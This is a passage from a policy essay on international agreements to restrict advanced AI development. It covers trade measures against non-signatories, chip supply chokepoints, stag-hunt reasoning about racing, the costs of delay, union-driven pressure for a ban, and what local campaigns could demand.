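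A complete ban avoids these arguments while it lasts, but it also gives up useful systems and postpones the question of how to lift it. Countries could also use the two approaches one after the other. Scher and colleagues describe a sequence in which the United States and China first exchange information, then notify each other of large training runs, and accept limits only after testing the inspections.

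### Countries that stay outside

Banning a technology that one country could use to endanger everyone is a weakest-link problem, so a treaty has to deal with countries that don't sign. Barrett has emphasised the two devices that the Montreal Protocol used: a minimum participation rule, under which the treaty binds nobody until enough countries have ratified it, and limits on trade with countries that stay out.

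Trade restrictions and a ratification threshold can work together. Suppose a country gains 30 units by staying outside a treaty and continuing its AI research, but loses 2 units of trade for every member that refuses to deal with it. With ten members it loses only 20, so it stays out. With more than fifteen, it does better by joining. The first fifteen countries to join therefore take a risk, unless the treaty only comes into force when the sixteenth ratifies.

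The draft by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on trade. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but would normally refuse to sell the chips, or the machines for making them, to countries outside the agreement. The draft also restricts sales of other advanced chips to those countries. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Robert Trager and colleagues have suggested a similar system in which an international body would certify countries that enforce its standards, and certified countries would limit trade in AI products with the rest.

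For AI, the number of members matters less than what they make. The supply of advanced chips has several chokepoints, which Scher and colleagues described as they stood in 2025:

| Step | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, an American company, for the vast majority of AI chips |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, a Dutch company, alone |
| Manufacture of the main processors | TSMC, a Taiwanese company, for around 90 per cent |
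| High-speed memory | Two or three companies |

A finished chip needs all of these steps, so the scarcest one limits how many chips the world can make. The weakest-link rule applies here too, but it helps those who want to restrict AI. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States agreed to supply only treaty members, they could slow everyone else without their consent, and if just one or two of them refused to supply non-members, that would have much of the same effect. Taiwan's disputed status would complicate its membership, but it already accepts international inspections of its nuclear facilities without belonging to the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

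This power would probably last only for some years. A country that lost its supply would keep its existing chips and have a strong incentive to develop its own. China already makes some notable AI chips. If each year an excluded country lost a fifth of its chips to wear, but better methods tripled what it could do with each remaining chip, its effective computing power would still grow 2.4-fold a year. This is much slower than the recent pace at the frontier, where training runs have grown four- or fivefold a year on top of the improvement in methods.

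If trade measures failed, the draft would let members impose sanctions, then sabotage a dangerous project or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres, even in a country that never signed. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large groups of chips. The draft acknowledges that such rules are hard to enforce. North Korea withdrew from the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and built a bomb despite sanctions.

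### Whether rivals would join

R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, considers local pressure for worldwide agreements futile. Its paper *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* argues that no major power will give up a capability while its adversaries pursue it openly or in secret. The paper also calls global control unwise, because reducing one danger can increase others, including war. It accepts that treaties can restrain some malicious uses, but prefers constant communication, professional standards and an America that keeps up with its rivals.

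The prediction about rivals assumes that each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith shows why this may be false. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of human extinction if your country rushes to build superintelligence, 60 per cent if only your rival rushes, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. If the rival is going to rush anyway, you may as well rush, since you are slightly safer and would prefer to win. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 per cent. Let V be the value to you of a world your country dominates, and W the value of a world that both countries share. Rushing is then worthwhile only if

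0.5V > 0.9W,

which means valuing domination at least 1.8 times as highly as sharing.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is stable for both countries to race or for both to hold back, so each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If American politicians keep saying that China will never cooperate, they may make it true.

However, the argument works only if both governments believe the danger is real. A government that puts the risk at 1 per cent will race even if its rival stops. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in 2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. R Street is therefore probably right that governments will not agree while they hold their present beliefs, but its claim that they never will is too strong.

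Its warning about war deserves more weight. The draft cites the Israeli and American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Bombing a data centre in Russia would be much more dangerous. A treaty that depends on such threats could cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent, especially if the evidence of a secret project turned out to be wrong.

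Global control could also give a few officials too much power, since the people who restrict AI everywhere might be the only ones able to use the best of it. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is worse in this respect, because the winner might be a company in which one to ten people control a superintelligence. That answer has some force, but it assumes that someone could control a superintelligence. People who doubt this have more reason to compare the treaty with extinction than with the power such a company would hold.

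### What a few years would be worth

An agreement that some parties evade, or that eventually collapses, could still be useful. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that controlled computing power could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, but he is much less hopeful about decades. The early years are probably the most valuable, because AI safety researchers would solve the easier problems first.

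Smaller coalitions would gain less time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would last perhaps two years without enforcement elsewhere.

Delay is also harmful if safe superintelligence would cure diseases or prevent other disasters. Carlsmith puts the average person's chance of dying in a given year at about 0.75 per cent, and the yearly chance of some other catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples civilisation at about 0.1 per cent. If another year of safety research lowered the risk from AI by half a percentage point, the delay would be worthwhile for civilisation as a whole, but not for an average person who cares only about living long enough to benefit. Bostrom argued in 2026 that delays of more than a few years are seldom in the interests of people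 alive today. Carlsmith, who gives future generations much more weight, thinks several years would easily be justified.

Carlsmith also takes Drexler's main fear seriously. A pause could let authoritarian countries catch up, particularly if democracies restrict only themselves or reveal their methods to international inspectors, and those countries could then use AI to dominate others permanently. Governments have to weigh this risk against the risk from AI itself, and the balance could change during a pause. Carlsmith therefore prefers rules that governments can tighten or relax as they learn more, and disagrees with campaigners who want to give up technical safety research and work only for a ban.

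### Turning job losses into pressure for a ban

None of these agreements will happen unless governments want them. *Automation and its Discontents* (Sterri and Skjelbred, 2025) suggests that workers could pressure governments to act. If AI replaced people quickly, mass unemployment could anger workers in many countries at once. Unions, which have more members than AI safety groups and some experience of cooperating across borders, could demand that governments freeze AI before it took more jobs. The freeze would also protect people from more powerful systems, even if few union members worried about extinction.

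Sterri and Skjelbred made their proposal in reply to three other philosophers, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who suggested using AI accidents to win support for a ban. They object that a small accident may look like a fault that engineers can fix, a large one may come too late, and there may be no warning at all. Companies would find it harder to dismiss millions of lost jobs as a technical fault.

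The British trial described earlier, in which job losses moved people to act more than the risk of extinction did, partly supports the idea. But workers who fear for their jobs mainly want to stop companies from using AI, and a union could settle for job guarantees or compensation while research continued, just as residents can stop campaigning once a data centre has moved elsewhere. China also doesn't permit independent unions, so the movement would be weakest in one of the two countries whose agreement matters most.

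Sterri and Skjelbred think gradual job losses from automation would produce little protest, because people would blame themselves or find other work. They therefore suggest that safety campaigns might at first support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a basic income. They call this ethically dubious and warn that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power or make war more likely.

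The plan would probably fail in practice as well. Unions would have little reason to trust allies who had helped put their members out of work, and the paper acknowledges that the plan could defeat itself if the public learned of it. Campaigners could drop this part of the proposal and still work with unions, by supporting protections for workers now and asking unions to back a treaty in return.

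### What a local campaign could ask for

Several demands based on the draft treaties are within reach of a town, state or single country. The simplest is a resolution like the ones Vermont's towns passed in 1982, calling on the national government to negotiate limits that would also bind its rivals. A legislature could go further and pass a law restricting large training runs that takes effect only when other named countries adopt the same limits. Such a law would show that the country was willing to stop, which could matter a great deal in a stag hunt, and the country would not have to give up its lead in the meantime.

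Places that host data centres could ask operators for a record of their AI chips. Scher and colleagues want governments to start locating AI chips before any treaty exists, because chips become harder to locate as they spread. A state could require every large data centre to register how many chips it has, report when chips leave, and leave room for monitoring equipment. In most places this would need a state law, because a zoning board can seldom consider anything except local effects. Companies would object to revealing trade secrets, so the register might have to be confidential.

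A local moratorium can make a later treaty harder to check. Inspectors would prefer a few very large sites that they already know about, but local bans might push companies to scatter their chips among many smaller buildings or move them to countries that keep no records.

Campaigners could also ask for money to develop the inspection technology. Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it would take two to five years to build chips that could reliably report or limit their own use, even if a fairly capable government tried to tamper with them. A state with strong universities could pay for some of this work without waiting for the federal government. The state could also protect employees who report secret training runs, as California already does for those who report catastrophic risks.

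A campaign in a country that supplies chipmaking machines could achieve more than one almost anywhere else. Dutch voters can ask their government to let ASML sell its machines only to buyers that accept inspections, even though they can't stop AI research in California or Beijing. ASML would lose sales and other governments would retaliate, so Dutch politicians would want the other supplier countries to act with them.

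None of this would lower anyone's electricity bill or make a data centre quieter. A campaign that depends on the neighbours' support would also have to demand lower bills and less noise, and keep demanding the chip register when the company offered quieter fans to settle the dispute.
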